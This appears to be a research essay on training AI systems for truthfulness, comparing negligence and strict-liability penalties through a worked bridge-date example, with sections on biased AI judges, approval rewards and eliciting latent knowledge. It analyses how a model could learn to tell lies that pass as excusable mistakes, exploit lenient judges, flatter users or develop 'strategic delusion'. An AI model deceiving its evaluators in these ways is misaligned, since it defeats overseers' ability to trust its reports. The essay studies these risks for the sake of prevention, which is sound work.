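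The evaluators then compare the statement with what other AI systems would have said. They can do this by putting systems built for similar purposes in as similar a situation as possible. Evans and colleagues give the example of a sales system that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when the hats block only one band of it, UVB. If almost all other sales systems would describe the hats more accurately or say "I don't know", the claim is negligent. This method fails if few comparable systems exist, or if every sales system is rewarded for sales and so makes the same false claim. The evaluators could build their own system for comparison, but doing so for every field would be expensive.

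In the other method, evaluators give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, which for a clear factual claim can be the probability that it is true. They also train a varied group of benchmark systems to approximate these scores, with limits on computing resources to keep the comparison fair. A statement is negligent only if the evaluators and the benchmark both score it below a set threshold. The benchmark systems can assess claims about hats without being able to sell hats. However, people may find it harder to score single statements consistently than to say which of two is more accurate.

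Neither method adjusts for how weak the particular system was. If it did, an unscrupulous company could avoid blame by deploying a weak system, or one that seemed weak. In training, both methods therefore penalise a model for errors it cannot yet recognise, which Shah expected to add only noise. But if a benchmark recognised the error from the same pages, the pages must contain something a model could learn to use. Bottman and Oblomkov found that a reward could improve a model in that situation.

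### Applying the test to the bridges

Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and evaluators who have read the archive score a correct year 0.98 and a wrong one 0.02. A benchmark based only on the two reference works cannot separate misprinted years from correct ones. If it is trained to predict the evaluators' scores, its best prediction for the strong class is the average score, 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.88. For the weak class, the same calculation gives 0.60. The benchmark is therefore another way to estimate the class averages that removed most of the noise from the reward.

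| Flat statement of a year | Evaluators | Benchmark | Negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misprint in both reference works | 0.02 | 0.88 | No |
| Wrong year from a single undated web page | 0.02 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Correct year from a single undated web page | 0.98 | 0.60 | No |
| Misprint contradicted by the engineer's death, current benchmark | 0.02 | 0.88 | No |
| The same misprint, later benchmark that compares the dates | 0.02 | 0.10 | Yes |

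The copied misprint is an excusable falsehood because only the evaluators give it a low score. The wrong year from the web page is negligent because the benchmark could also detect that the evidence was weak. The last two rows differ only in the benchmark, so updating the benchmark raises the standard.

The correct year from the web page is a lucky truth, and it passes only because these evaluators had the archive. Without the archive, they would score the statement about 0.60, and it would count as negligent under the test. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could remove or reverse a penalty if the statement later proves true. If they cancel the penalty without giving a reward, weak-class statements average 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2. If they also give the usual +1, the average returns to −0.6. The model should decline in either case. In training, however, the penalty may already have changed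 the model's parameters, so the developer would have to delay the reward or compensate for it later.

Stated probabilities need an exception. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability that a bridge opened in the misprinted year. The evaluators know that this is far too high, but the benchmark, which is based on the books, puts the probability at 88%. The statement might score poorly against both, although it is closer to the truth than the benchmark's estimate. Evans and colleagues therefore exempt any probability between the benchmark's and the evaluators'. A model can't exploit this by always answering 60%, because for the 90 correct years the evaluators' probability is 98%, and 60% falls outside the range.

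Evaluators could assess a whole system by averaging its scores, but then many half-truths would count as much as a clear lie. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring the severity of each falsehood as (1 − accuracy)^*a*, where a larger *a* gives more weight to the worst ones. When *a* is 1, it takes ten statements with an accuracy of 0.9 to equal one obvious falsehood. It takes 100 when *a* is 2, and 10,000 when *a* is 4.

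A developer who used this measure as a training penalty would also have to change the penalty's size. If a statement with accuracy *p* earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*), the model should decline when *p* is below 75%. Squaring (1 − *p*) lowers that threshold to about 57%, so the model would learn to answer questions where its accuracy is between 57% and 75%. Restoring the 75% threshold would require raising the multiplier from 3 to 12.

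### Keeping later information out of the benchmark

A benchmark must have only the information available when the system made its statement. Suppose a library puts the newspaper archive online a year later, and the developers add it to the benchmark's training data. The benchmark may then give the misprint a low score because the archive contains the right year, and the test would wrongly classify the system as negligent.

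Researchers who test forecasting models on past events have a way to detect such knowledge. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks a model what happened on a given date without supplying any news from the period, so the model can answer only from memory. Evaluators could check a benchmark the same way, by asking the model when the bridge opened without showing it the books. If the model gives the right year, the comparison is no longer fair.

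Search tools can leak later information too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) used an automated judge to flag forecasts that might have benefited from such leaks. Roughly 80% of the forecasts it removed did not show the problem, and removing them made no material difference to the results. *Hindcast* (2026) gives models an archive fixed at the date of the forecast instead of the live web. A developer who saved every page a model could reach during training could use those pages in the benchmark, but recreating them years later would be much harder.

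### When is a judgement better than the fact?

Once the evaluators know that a year is wrong, a developer could apply the penalty without a judge. This would avoid any bias in the judge's estimates, because outcomes give the right average, but outcomes are noisy and a judge's estimates can be steadier.

In the bridge example, a statement that is true with probability *p* earns 4*p* − 3 points on average. A judge who estimates *p* from the evidence can award that amount directly. Suppose the judge thinks 70% of weak-class statements are true, when 60% are. The judge then awards each statement −0.2 instead of −0.6, an error of 0.4. Averaged over *n* questions, outcome-based rewards have an expected squared error of 3.84/*n*, while the judge's squared error stays at 0.16. The judge is more accurate for fewer than 24 questions, and the outcomes are more accurate for more than 24. If the judge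 puts the strong class at 80% instead of 90%, the outcomes are more accurate after nine questions, because outcome-based rewards vary less in that class.

The model learns to answer if the average reward for answering is above zero, and to decline if it is below. A judge who rates weak statements 70% likely to be true still teaches it to decline weak questions, however long training lasts. If the judge rates them 80% likely, each weak statement earns +0.2, so the model learns to answer, and more training strengthens the mistake. With outcome-based rewards, the risk of teaching this mistake falls as the number of questions grows. In a sample of 10 weak questions, there is a 17% chance that at least eight of the answers are true, which would make answering look better than declining. In a sample of 100, the chance that answering looks better is less than one in a thousand.

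A fallible judge is therefore most useful when outcomes are scarce, or when the evidence is far enough from the threshold that a moderate error doesn't matter. Outcomes are better when the developer has a large answer key and the judge may be wrong about a whole kind of evidence. The developer can also use outcomes to check the judge. The average reward from 100 checked weak statements has a standard error of about 0.2, which is small enough to detect a judge whose rewards are 0.8 too high.

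*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that scoring decisions by their outcomes measures the wrong thing, because outcomes depend partly on luck. It accepts outcomes as a measure only under strong assumptions, such as the decision maker having suitable incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities. The objection is strongest for a single decision. Training on thousands of similar questions with a well-chosen penalty comes much closer to meeting those assumptions.

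### Judges who know how things turned out

A judge who knows that a statement was false may find it hard to assess the evidence as it looked beforehand. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with descriptions of medical decisions. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of the experiment with 692 people. They all read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Some participants read that his physician decided to operate, and others that the patient decided. Each participant was told either that the operation succeeded or that it failed.

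Participants rated the decision from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to +3, for clearly correct. The physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, and the patient's averaged 1.76 and 0.90. Most participants thought the outcome ought to count. But 44 said it probably or definitely should not, and their ratings still averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. The replication used only one scenario, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other decisions.

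Across both kinds of decision maker, failure lowered the rating by 1.1 points on a scale six points long, or about 18% of its length. Suppose a judge of the bridge statements shifts its ratings by a similar proportion, adding 0.2 to the apparent support for a true statement and subtracting 0.2 for a false one. A statement in the strong class that is false because of a misprint then falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and fails the 75% standard, while a statement in the weak class that is true by luck rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and passes. Every true statement now earns +1 and every false one −3, as under the outcome-based reward. The model would still learn the right behaviour, but the judge would have removed none of the noise from the reward.

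The two sets of scores in the negligence test offer some protection against hindsight, because the evaluators need to know the outcome but the benchmark can be set without it. A single person who reads the archive and then decides what the model should have known lacks this protection.

The evidence about outcome bias in AI judges is less direct. Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026) studied how chance outcomes affect the lessons that language models write for themselves. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools and a log showing which had been more reliable. In one condition, a scripted agent used the more reliable tool, which failed by chance. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full log before choosing a tool for the next run.

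Across 11 recent models, the second session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Some of these choices were defensible, because a recent failure might mean the tool had broken. The effect was about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, compared with 18 when it didn't. Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no effect.

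Nakayashiki also told the lesson-writing models to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome. This instruction states the evidence-based standard, but it reduced the rate of worse choices only to 7.5%. Using the same neutral instruction for successes and failures, and inviting the model to say that nothing needed to change, reduced the rate to 3.1%. Changing the judge's task may therefore work better than warning the judge about bias, although the study did not compare the two remedies directly.

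The experiment measured later choices, not ratings of past decisions. For ratings, Nakayashiki cites a 2024 paper by Almeida and colleagues, which replicated a study on legal responsibility and found much larger hindsight effects in language models than in people. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related fault in AI judges, which may overlook errors of reasoning and consider only whether the final result is correct. Such a judge would approve a statement that happened to be true, even if the model had argued for it badly.

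An earlier verdict can also influence a judge. Evans and colleagues propose automatic checks for most statements and thorough investigations for the uncertain ones. But according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), information about a previous evaluation shifted the scores given by seven of eight models in the same direction. The thorough investigation should therefore start without the result of the automatic check.

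### Judges who cannot acquit

An evidence-based reward requires a judge to clear a system that did nothing wrong, and some models are bad at this. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave models the log of a simple game in which a scorekeeper reported the points for each round. After the fourth round, the scorekeeper might have started reporting the opposite of every result. The models also saw one independently verified result, which was enough to show whether the scorekeeper was lying.

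Qwen2.5-72B identified every lying scorekeeper, but it also made an accusation 38% of the time when the scorekeeper was honest and nothing in the game had changed. It was always right in that situation when the prompt stated the answer, so it had no difficulty reading the logs. The test used older open models that had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so current models that reason first may do better.

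If a judge wrongly condemned a fraction *e* of all statements in the strong class, including the true ones, the class would average 1 − 4*e* points. At an error rate of 38%, the average would be −0.52, and the model would learn to decline even its best-supported questions. The negligence test prevents this if the evaluators know the truth, because a statement they score highly cannot be condemned, however harsh the benchmark. Only the 10 misprints could then be condemned, so at the same error rate the strong class would average 0.85 and the model would still answer.

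Requiring both scores to be low gives no such protection against leniency. If the benchmark is too generous, the rule will excuse a falsehood even when the evaluators are certain it is false.

### Rewarding what is credible

Judges are often too generous to statements that look well supported. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that fake references and rich formatting influenced both human and AI judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites studies in which AI judges favoured an authoritative tone and fluent style that had no direct bearing on factual correctness. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), AI judges comparing correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems tended to choose the more capable model's solution, sometimes wrongly. The paper suggests this is because more capable models express their answers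 more convincingly.

In the bridge example, suppose a formatted answer with a reference looks 20 percentage points more reliable than a plain one. A benchmark that would score a plain weak-class statement 0.60 scores the formatted version 0.80, so the test excuses all 40 falsehoods in that class. The average reward for a weak statement rises from −0.6 to 1, and the model learns to answer every weak question. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training will reinforce whatever style gets falsehoods excused.

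Citations make a judge's work easier. In 2021, OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected references for its answers. In 2022, DeepMind trained GopherCite to support its answers with quotations. Both developers used human preferences in training, and these citations let raters check an answer without researching the subject themselves. But a rater who checks only whether a quotation supports an answer has not checked whether the quotation is true.

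A reward based on whether a cited source supports the statement would give full marks to all 10 misprints, since the model can quote two reference works for each. It would do the same for all 100 weak-class statements, because the undated web page contains the year the model states. A model that noticed the contradiction with the engineer's death and declined to give a year would score lower than one that copied the error.

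Under Evans and colleagues' condition, the system must have good reason to believe its source. This would deal with the web page, but it requires the judge to assess sources as well as quotations. Two books that copied the same older book are weaker evidence than two independent ones, but a rater who looks only at the quotations will not see the difference.

AI judges may be especially forgiving of reliance on bad advice. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared how people and language models assigned fault in stories about healthcare. Some characters knew the relevant information, some could have obtained it, and others had no access to it. On a seven-point scale, the models rated fault at 2.90 on average, and people rated it at 4.84. The models' ratings for characters who had received bad advice were much closer to their ratings for characters without access than for those who knew.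 If AI judges treat AI systems the same way, they will readily excuse a model that trusted a poor source.

### The incentive not to look

Suppose the model can search the newspaper archive before it answers a strong question. Each search deducts 0.05 points and reveals any misprint, in which case the model says "I don't know". Under the outcome-based reward, a model that never searches averages 0.60. One that always searches scores 1 on the 90 correct years and 0 on the 10 misprints, so after the deduction it averages 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

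A judge who gives a flat +1 to every well-supported statement reverses this incentive. Without a search, all 100 years are well supported and the model averages 1. After a search, the misprinted years are no longer well supported, so its average falls to 0.85. Even if searching carried no penalty, the average would fall to 0.90, because a search can lower the reward for a statement but never raise it.

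| Reward rule | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if true, −3 if false | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Flat +1 for every well-supported statement | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 4*p* − 3, where *p* is the strength of the evidence after any search | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| +1, but −3 for a falsehood that a search would have revealed | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The third row shows that evidence-based rewards don't have to discourage searching. If the reward rises with the strength of the evidence, an unchecked year earns 0.6 and a confirmed one earns 1. This gives the model the same reason to search as the outcome-based reward does, as long as the judge can see whether it searched and what it found. The flat reward fails because it is the same for a 90% chance of being right as for certainty.

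The fourth row gives Evans and colleagues' reply, that information counts as available if a system could easily access it. If the archive was easy to search, then repeating the misprint was not excusable. The benchmark would search the archive and give the year a low score, and the model would receive the full penalty for not searching it.

The judge then has to decide what counts as easy. Under the outcome-based reward, a search that finds every misprint gains the model 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 points on average, so it is worthwhile if it uses fewer points than that. A judge could apply the same limit and treat information as available whenever looking for it would have used less than 0.30 points. A judge who excused the model from any search using more than 0.02 points would teach it to skip this one. A judge who expected the model to spend 2 points on every question would penalise it for missing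 misprints that were not worth finding. With outcome-based rewards, nobody has to set this limit, because the model learns from its scores whether a search is worthwhile.

Studies of how people judge negligence suggest two ways to set the standard. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) uses simulated people to repeat Chris Jaeger's experiment on how members of the public make these judgements. The experiment contrasts an economic standard, under which it is reasonable to skip an expensive precaution, with a social standard, under which it is reasonable to follow common practice. The 0.30 limit is an economic standard. Comparing a system with others in its field is closer to a social one, and it works only if some of those systems search. If developers have trained all of them with a flat reward for well-supported statements, none will have learned to open the archive, and relying on the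 misprint will seem excusable by comparison.

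## What would a capable system learn if excusable falsehoods went unpunished?

A capable system could learn to tell lies that look like honest mistakes, a worry that one commenter raised in the discussion under Shah's comment. If evaluators punish only negligence, a system may gain by lying wherever it knows the truth but expects them to think it could not have known. The commenter drew a comparison with "strict liability", the legal term for making people pay for harm they cause whether or not they were at fault. If every falsehood were penalized, the system would gain nothing by looking ignorant.

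Suppose the model in the bridge example learned the true opening year, 1896, from a newspaper notice in its original training data. The two reference works in its prompt give 1894, and so does the user, whose town has already printed posters for the anniversary. The judge has a record of the two books but does not know about the notice. If the model answers 1894 and somebody later discovers the error, it will look like a misprint copied from the books.

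### When lying pays

Let a true statement earn 1 point, an excused falsehood also 1, and an unexcused one −3. The user's approval adds 0.4 if the model gives the year on the posters. If *e* is the chance that the judge excuses the falsehood, lying earns on average

$$e-3(1-e)+0.4=4e-2.6.$$

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so lying earns more on average once *e* exceeds 90%. That threshold would be 97.5% with a bonus of 0.1 and 75% with a bonus of 1.

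Under strict liability, a discovered lie scores −3 + 0.4 = −2.6, so lying is never worthwhile if discovery is certain. If the chance of discovery is *d*, and undiscovered falsehoods are scored as truths, a lie scores 1.4 − 4*d* on average, which beats honesty when *d* is below 10%. Under a negligence rule, the chance of a penalty is *d*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the chance that the judge accepts the excuse. If the judge rejects 20% of excuses and every falsehood is discovered, the chance of a penalty is 20%, and this lie scores worse than honesty. If only 40% of falsehoods are discovered, the chance falls to 8%, and the lie scores better again.

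The argument assumes that the system knows more than the judge supposes and can tell which falsehoods the judge will excuse. It also assumes that the truth eventually comes out, since otherwise strict liability has no advantage. Finally, it assumes that the lie earns some reward unrelated to truth. Without the 0.4, a lie that is certain to be excused earns exactly what the truth earns.

When Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021, a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost any question, so evaluators could usually know more than the system. They expected evaluators to lose this advantage on some topics before AI surpassed people on all of them. Since their negligence test uses contemporary AI as its benchmark, the system furthest ahead of the others can tell the most lies that would be excused.

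Such lies would also be hard to detect from a system's overall record. A judge who expects 10 misprints in every 100 strong statements would not be suspicious of 10 falsehoods, even if the model knew the right year each time. Evans and colleagues describe a similar trick with stated probabilities, in which a system could give 90% to nine statements it knows are true and one it knows is false, and remain perfectly calibrated.

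### What the judge has to know under each rule

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compared the two legal rules by the incentives they give people to reduce accidents. Like Shah, he set aside questions of fairness. In his simplest case, a driver chooses a level of care, *x*, and how many miles to drive, *y*. Each mile brings an expected accident loss of *l*(*x*), which falls as care rises, so total expected losses are *y* × *l*(*x*).

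Under strict liability, a driver pays for all the losses he causes, so he has a reason to consider both how carefully and how much he drives. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care pays nothing, however far he drives. He will take due care but drive too much, perhaps going out on a whim even though each trip puts pedestrians at some risk.

A language model could make the equivalent mistake by volunteering well-supported facts that nobody needs. Suppose an unrequested opening year gives a reader 0.2 points of benefit when it is right and 3 points of harm when it is wrong. In the strong class, the average value is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.12, so the model should leave the year out. A judge who scores excused misprints as if they were true would give the year +0.2 every time, and the model would learn to include it.

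To apply a negligence rule, a court must also know what care was possible and what care the person took. Shavell assumes, for simplicity, that courts have no difficulty with this. That assumption fails in the objection's case, because the judge cannot see that the model remembers the newspaper notice. Under strict liability, the judge only has to know that the year was wrong and that the model stated it.

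Courts could in principle add mileage to the standard of care, but Shavell doubts they are competent to decide how many miles a person should drive. He adds that anything the standard omits, such as a firm's research into safety technology, will tend to go wrong in the same way. In the bridge example, the judge's standard covers the two books but omits what the model remembers.

Shavell suggests that strict liability may be easier to apply, but he does not conclude that it is better in general. His analysis leaves out the cost of running the legal system, and he notes that it cannot explain why negligence is the dominant rule in Anglo-American and Western European law. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises another 1980 article, by Rizzo, who preferred strict liability partly because technological change creates uncertainty. This reason applies to AI because a judge's estimate of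 what systems can recognise may be out of date within months.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies the same reasoning to developers. When a court decides whether a driver was negligent, it considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. The article predicts that courts will treat AI the same way, examining particular precautions but not the decision to train and deploy a poorly understood system. It therefore favours strict liability for training and deploying such systems. That would give developers a reason to prevent falsehoods, but it would not settle what they should reward in training.

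### Where the comparison with liability fails

A training reward affects a model only after it has given an answer, so the model doesn't need to foresee that the judge will excuse a false one. If it sometimes says 1894 when it has stored 1896, and those answers score higher than the honest ones, the updates can strengthen whatever internal features distinguish the questions where this happens from the rest.

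This also limits what either rule can do. In the small model with one adjustable number, the expected push towards lying is *q*(1 − *q*) times the difference in reward between the lie and the truth, where *q* is now the chance of a lie. When the excuse is certain, the difference is 0.4, so the push is 0.1 for a model that lies half the time and about 0.0004 for one that lies once in a thousand questions. The push grows as lies become more common, but a model that never tells such a lie during training is never rewarded for one.

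Under strict liability, when discovery is certain, the difference in reward is −3.6. For the model that lies once in a thousand questions, the push against lying is only 0.0036, so strict liability can stop a habit of lying from growing but is slow to remove a rare one.

The threat of a lawsuit can influence a person for years, but a deployed model with fixed parameters does not change when somebody discovers that it said something false. The developer has to use the discovery in later training.

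One disadvantage of strict liability in law disappears in training. Shavell found that when injurers compensate careful victims for every loss, the victims have too little reason to limit their own exposure to risk. A training penalty compensates nobody, so the town still has to reprint its posters, and its officials have as much reason as before to check the year.

### Does training on approval produce convincing falsehoods?

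The 0.4 stands for something that developers do reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people who compare or rate a model's answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising for those preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

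*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a toy reward in which the judge gives +1 to a response that reinforces the user's stated belief, even if the belief is false, and 0 to one that politely corrects it.

An approval bonus makes lying more attractive. Training on approval may also make falsehoods harder to detect, but the best-known experiment on this is now in dispute. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The reward came from a model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments in one version, and from a model of general user preferences in another.

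Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward and 9.4 with the second, while accuracy barely changed. With the first reward, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. Wen and colleagues report that the trained models selected or invented supporting evidence and made consistent but untrue arguments. In a programming task, where the reward depended only on passing the two simplest tests, approval rose by 14.3 points, but correctness improved little.

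Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of this. They thought the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* said that Wen defended the setup as realistic, but the commenter was not persuaded.

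The dispute also affects later work. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, used the rise in approval as evidence for the theory that a small flaw in a reward can make a model jump to a very different kind of behaviour.

Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true in theory that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and they say that this has happened in systems on the market. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also cites several studies in which optimising for feedback led to manipulation or broader dishonesty. In its own experiments, the problem arises because the model is rewarded for changing someone's belief, regardless of how it does so.

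So there is good reason to expect an approval bonus like the 0.4, but the size of the effect on people's ability to spot errors is uncertain. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also had no rule for excusing well-supported falsehoods, so their experiment could not test whether a model would learn to exploit one.

### Learning to say what the evaluator would believe

A model could learn to tell excused lies even without an approval bonus, by learning to predict the judge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief will tamper with the camera, this part may represent the tampering internally even though the predicted video looks normal. The developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening.

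Developers can train the reporter only on cases that people can judge. One possible reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, answers from what the system has represented, so it would report the tampering. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video, so it would say that the diamond is safe. Both give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. If a human judge makes a mistake during training, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces the mistake.

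The bridge example shows how the choice of grader can create this preference. Suppose a model knows the true year for all 100 strong questions. It can give either the true year or the year in the books, which is misprinted in 10 cases. The totals leave out any approval bonus.

| Grader | Repeats the books | Gives the true year |
|---|---|---|
| Has only the books, and treats them as the answer key | 100 | 60 |
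| Has the archive, and excuses misprints | 100 | 100 |
| Has the archive, and penalises every falsehood | 60 | 100 |

The grader who has only the books penalises the model for being right when the books are wrong. Calling this rule strict liability would not help, because it would still teach the model to repeat errors in the answer key. The grader who has the archive but excuses misprints gives the model the same reward for correcting a misprint as for repeating it, so any small bonus for agreeing with the user decides which it learns to do. Only the grader who has the archive and penalises repeated misprints teaches the model to use what it knows.

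If a model could show its evidence, it could do better with a grader who has only the books. Suppose the grader awards 4*p* − 3 points, where *p* is how likely the statement looks to the grader. Repeating the misprint earns 0.6 points, because its *p* is 0.9. If the model gives the true year and quotes the newspaper notice, raising *p* for that year to 0.98, it earns 0.92. The honest answer then earns 0.32 points more than the misprint, which is still less than the 0.4 points for pleasing the user.

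Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own beliefs. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. A system is "robustly capable" if it makes the best possible decisions for its training reward under every change in its environment.

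They prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training, and a system could learn how those mistakes arise, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator and is dishonest. An evaluator that always trusts two books when they agree makes this kind of mistake. They also prove that perfect feedback during training does not guarantee honesty. If the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside the training data, a training method that does not favor any robustly capable system over another may still produce the simulator.

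Both results concern an ideal system that makes the best decision in every environment, which no existing system does. The second theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, not how likely it is. It also does not rule out methods that favour one kind of system over another based on something other than its answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one such proposal, which is to reject a reporter if its internal activity helps another model predict what a person will believe.

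Evans and colleagues had already mentioned the simplest hope, that a system trained to answer checkable questions truthfully would also answer uncheckable ones truthfully. They thought it very unclear whether this would happen.

### Removing the gain without punishing every mistake

A developer can remove the incentive to lie by making the lie lose more than 0.4 points on average compared with the truth, which can take much less than the full penalty. The table assumes that the judge always excuses the lie and, for an honest model whose only evidence is the two books, that somebody discovers every misprint.

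| Score for an excused falsehood | Honest average, strong class | Lying pays if the chance of discovery is |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.0 | anything |
| 0 | 0.9 | below 40% |
| −1 | 0.8 | below 20% |
| −3 | 0.6 | below 10% |
| −9 | 0 | below 4% |

A score of 0, which would satisfy Evans and colleagues, removes the gain as long as people discover at least 40% of such falsehoods. Shah preferred a positive reward, which leaves the gain in place if the reward is as large as the one for a truth. The weak class keeps its penalty of −3 here, so the model still declines to answer those questions.

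A developer could use later checks to find well-supported statements that were false and withdraw the rewards for them. Under strict liability, finding the opening notice is enough to withdraw the reward. Under a negligence rule, the developer must also show that the model knew about the notice. A search of the training data might find it, but that would not prove that the model remembered it.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists the chance that an injurer will never be sued among the factors that determine whether liability works well. The equivalent for an AI system is the chance that nobody ever checks a false statement.

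A developer who cannot check everything can audit a random sample. Suppose the judge gives +1 to every well-supported statement, but thoroughly investigates 1% of them and penalises any falsehood it finds, excusable or not. The lie loses its advantage when the penalty reaches 39 points, because an audited lie then scores 40 points less than a true statement, which averages to a loss of 0.4 per lie. An honest statement in the strong class has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being both misprinted and audited, so its average score falls only from 1 to 0.96.

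The drawback is noise, since one loss of 40 points in a thousand statements gives a variance of about 1.6, slightly more than the 1.44 from penalising every misprint by 3 points. Standard GRPO could also undo the scheme by cancelling the size of the penalty. If somebody discovers every falsehood anyway, scoring the excused ones just under 0.6 removes the gain, keeps the honest average the same, and produces about a hundredth of the variance.

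Auditors can also check whether a model's excused falsehoods agree with its users more often than chance would explain. Accidental misprints are unrelated to what users want to hear, so such a pattern gives the judge reason to suspect that the model knew the statements were false.

Follow-up questions make a lie harder to sustain. Evans and colleagues propose training a network to generate them automatically, and requiring that a system never lie to defend an earlier mistake. If a model that has learned the true year is questioned about newspaper coverage of the bridge, it must either reveal the notice or lie again. If each lie has an independent 95% chance of being excused, the chance that three in a row are all excused is 86%, which is below the 90% needed for lying to be worthwhile. Another model could generate the questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports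 a benefit from training models to argue against each other before an AI judge, but it also cites a project in which such training improved accuracy and taught models to exploit the judge.

Strict liability can discourage honest answers when lies are harder to discover than honest mistakes, as they may be if a capable system learns to lie where checking is difficult. Suppose an undiscovered falsehood earns 1 point, and people discover half of all honest misprints but only 5% of lies. The penalty must then exceed 19 points to make lying unprofitable. At 19 points, an honest misprint averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 19 = −9 points. When two reference works agree and a statement is 90% likely to be true, an honest answer therefore averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. With any heavier penalty, the model does better to say "I don't know" even in these cases. Bottman and Oblomkov's maths models reacted this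 way to a heavy penalty. Auditing a random sample of statements with equal thoroughness would narrow the gap between the two discovery rates, and the developer could then use a smaller penalty.

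## What does this mean for training systems to be honest?

An outcome-based penalty treats a model that copied a misprint in good faith the same as one that remembered the right year but gave a wrong one. A reward for honesty would distinguish them because it depends on whether a model believes what it states. Evans and colleagues considered making honesty the aim of training but decided against it. Since then, researchers have found ways to measure whether a model believes its own statements, at least in simple cases. A reward based on such a measure would not penalize sincere mistakes, but on its own it would give a model little incentive to be accurate.

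### Why *Truthful AI* chose truth over sincerity

One of their reasons is that they doubt anyone could find out what an arbitrary system believes. A developer who wanted a system that could lie might make it so hard to interpret that nobody could tell when it was lying. Training could have the same effect by accident, if models that escaped the honesty check earned more reward. Evans and colleagues also consider large networks of AI systems, which they compare to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know is false. A truthfulness standard could still hold the company responsible for misleading the public, even though the spokesperson did not lie.

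Another reason is that, even if the check on beliefs were perfect, a system rewarded for stating a falsehood and penalized for stating what it does not believe would do best by believing the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion".

In the earlier example, the user's approval adds 0.4 points if the model states 1894, the year on the town's posters, instead of the true year, 1896. Suppose a belief-based reward gives +1 to a statement that matches the model's belief and −3 to one that contradicts it. A model that knows the right year earns 1 point by stating 1896 and loses 2.6 by stating 1894. A model that has come to believe the year is 1894 earns 1.4 points by saying so.

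This can happen without the model planning it. If training strengthens whatever makes 1894 look correct to the model, its answers pass the honesty check and also please the user. Evans and colleagues add that a developer could create delusions on purpose, perhaps in a system whose beliefs change on demand. Such falsehoods would be harder to uncover than lies, because the system would answer follow-up questions sincerely but wrongly, and a lie detector that compares statements with beliefs would detect no mismatch.

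Evans and colleagues give no example of strategic delusion, and some incentives discourage it. A false belief can lower a model's score on other questions that the belief affects. If the wrong year turns a +1 into a −3 on one question with an answer key, the model loses 4 points, which cancels the gain from ten flattering answers. The risk is therefore greatest on subjects that nobody checks.

Evans and colleagues propose training for truthfulness through reinforcement learning, with people carefully judging whether each statement is true by clear criteria such as scientific accuracy. They think a system trained this way might become better than people at qualifying uncertain claims or pointing out flaws in its own evidence. But they warn that a person may label a false statement true or uncertain, out of malice or because the statement is complex and hard to evaluate.

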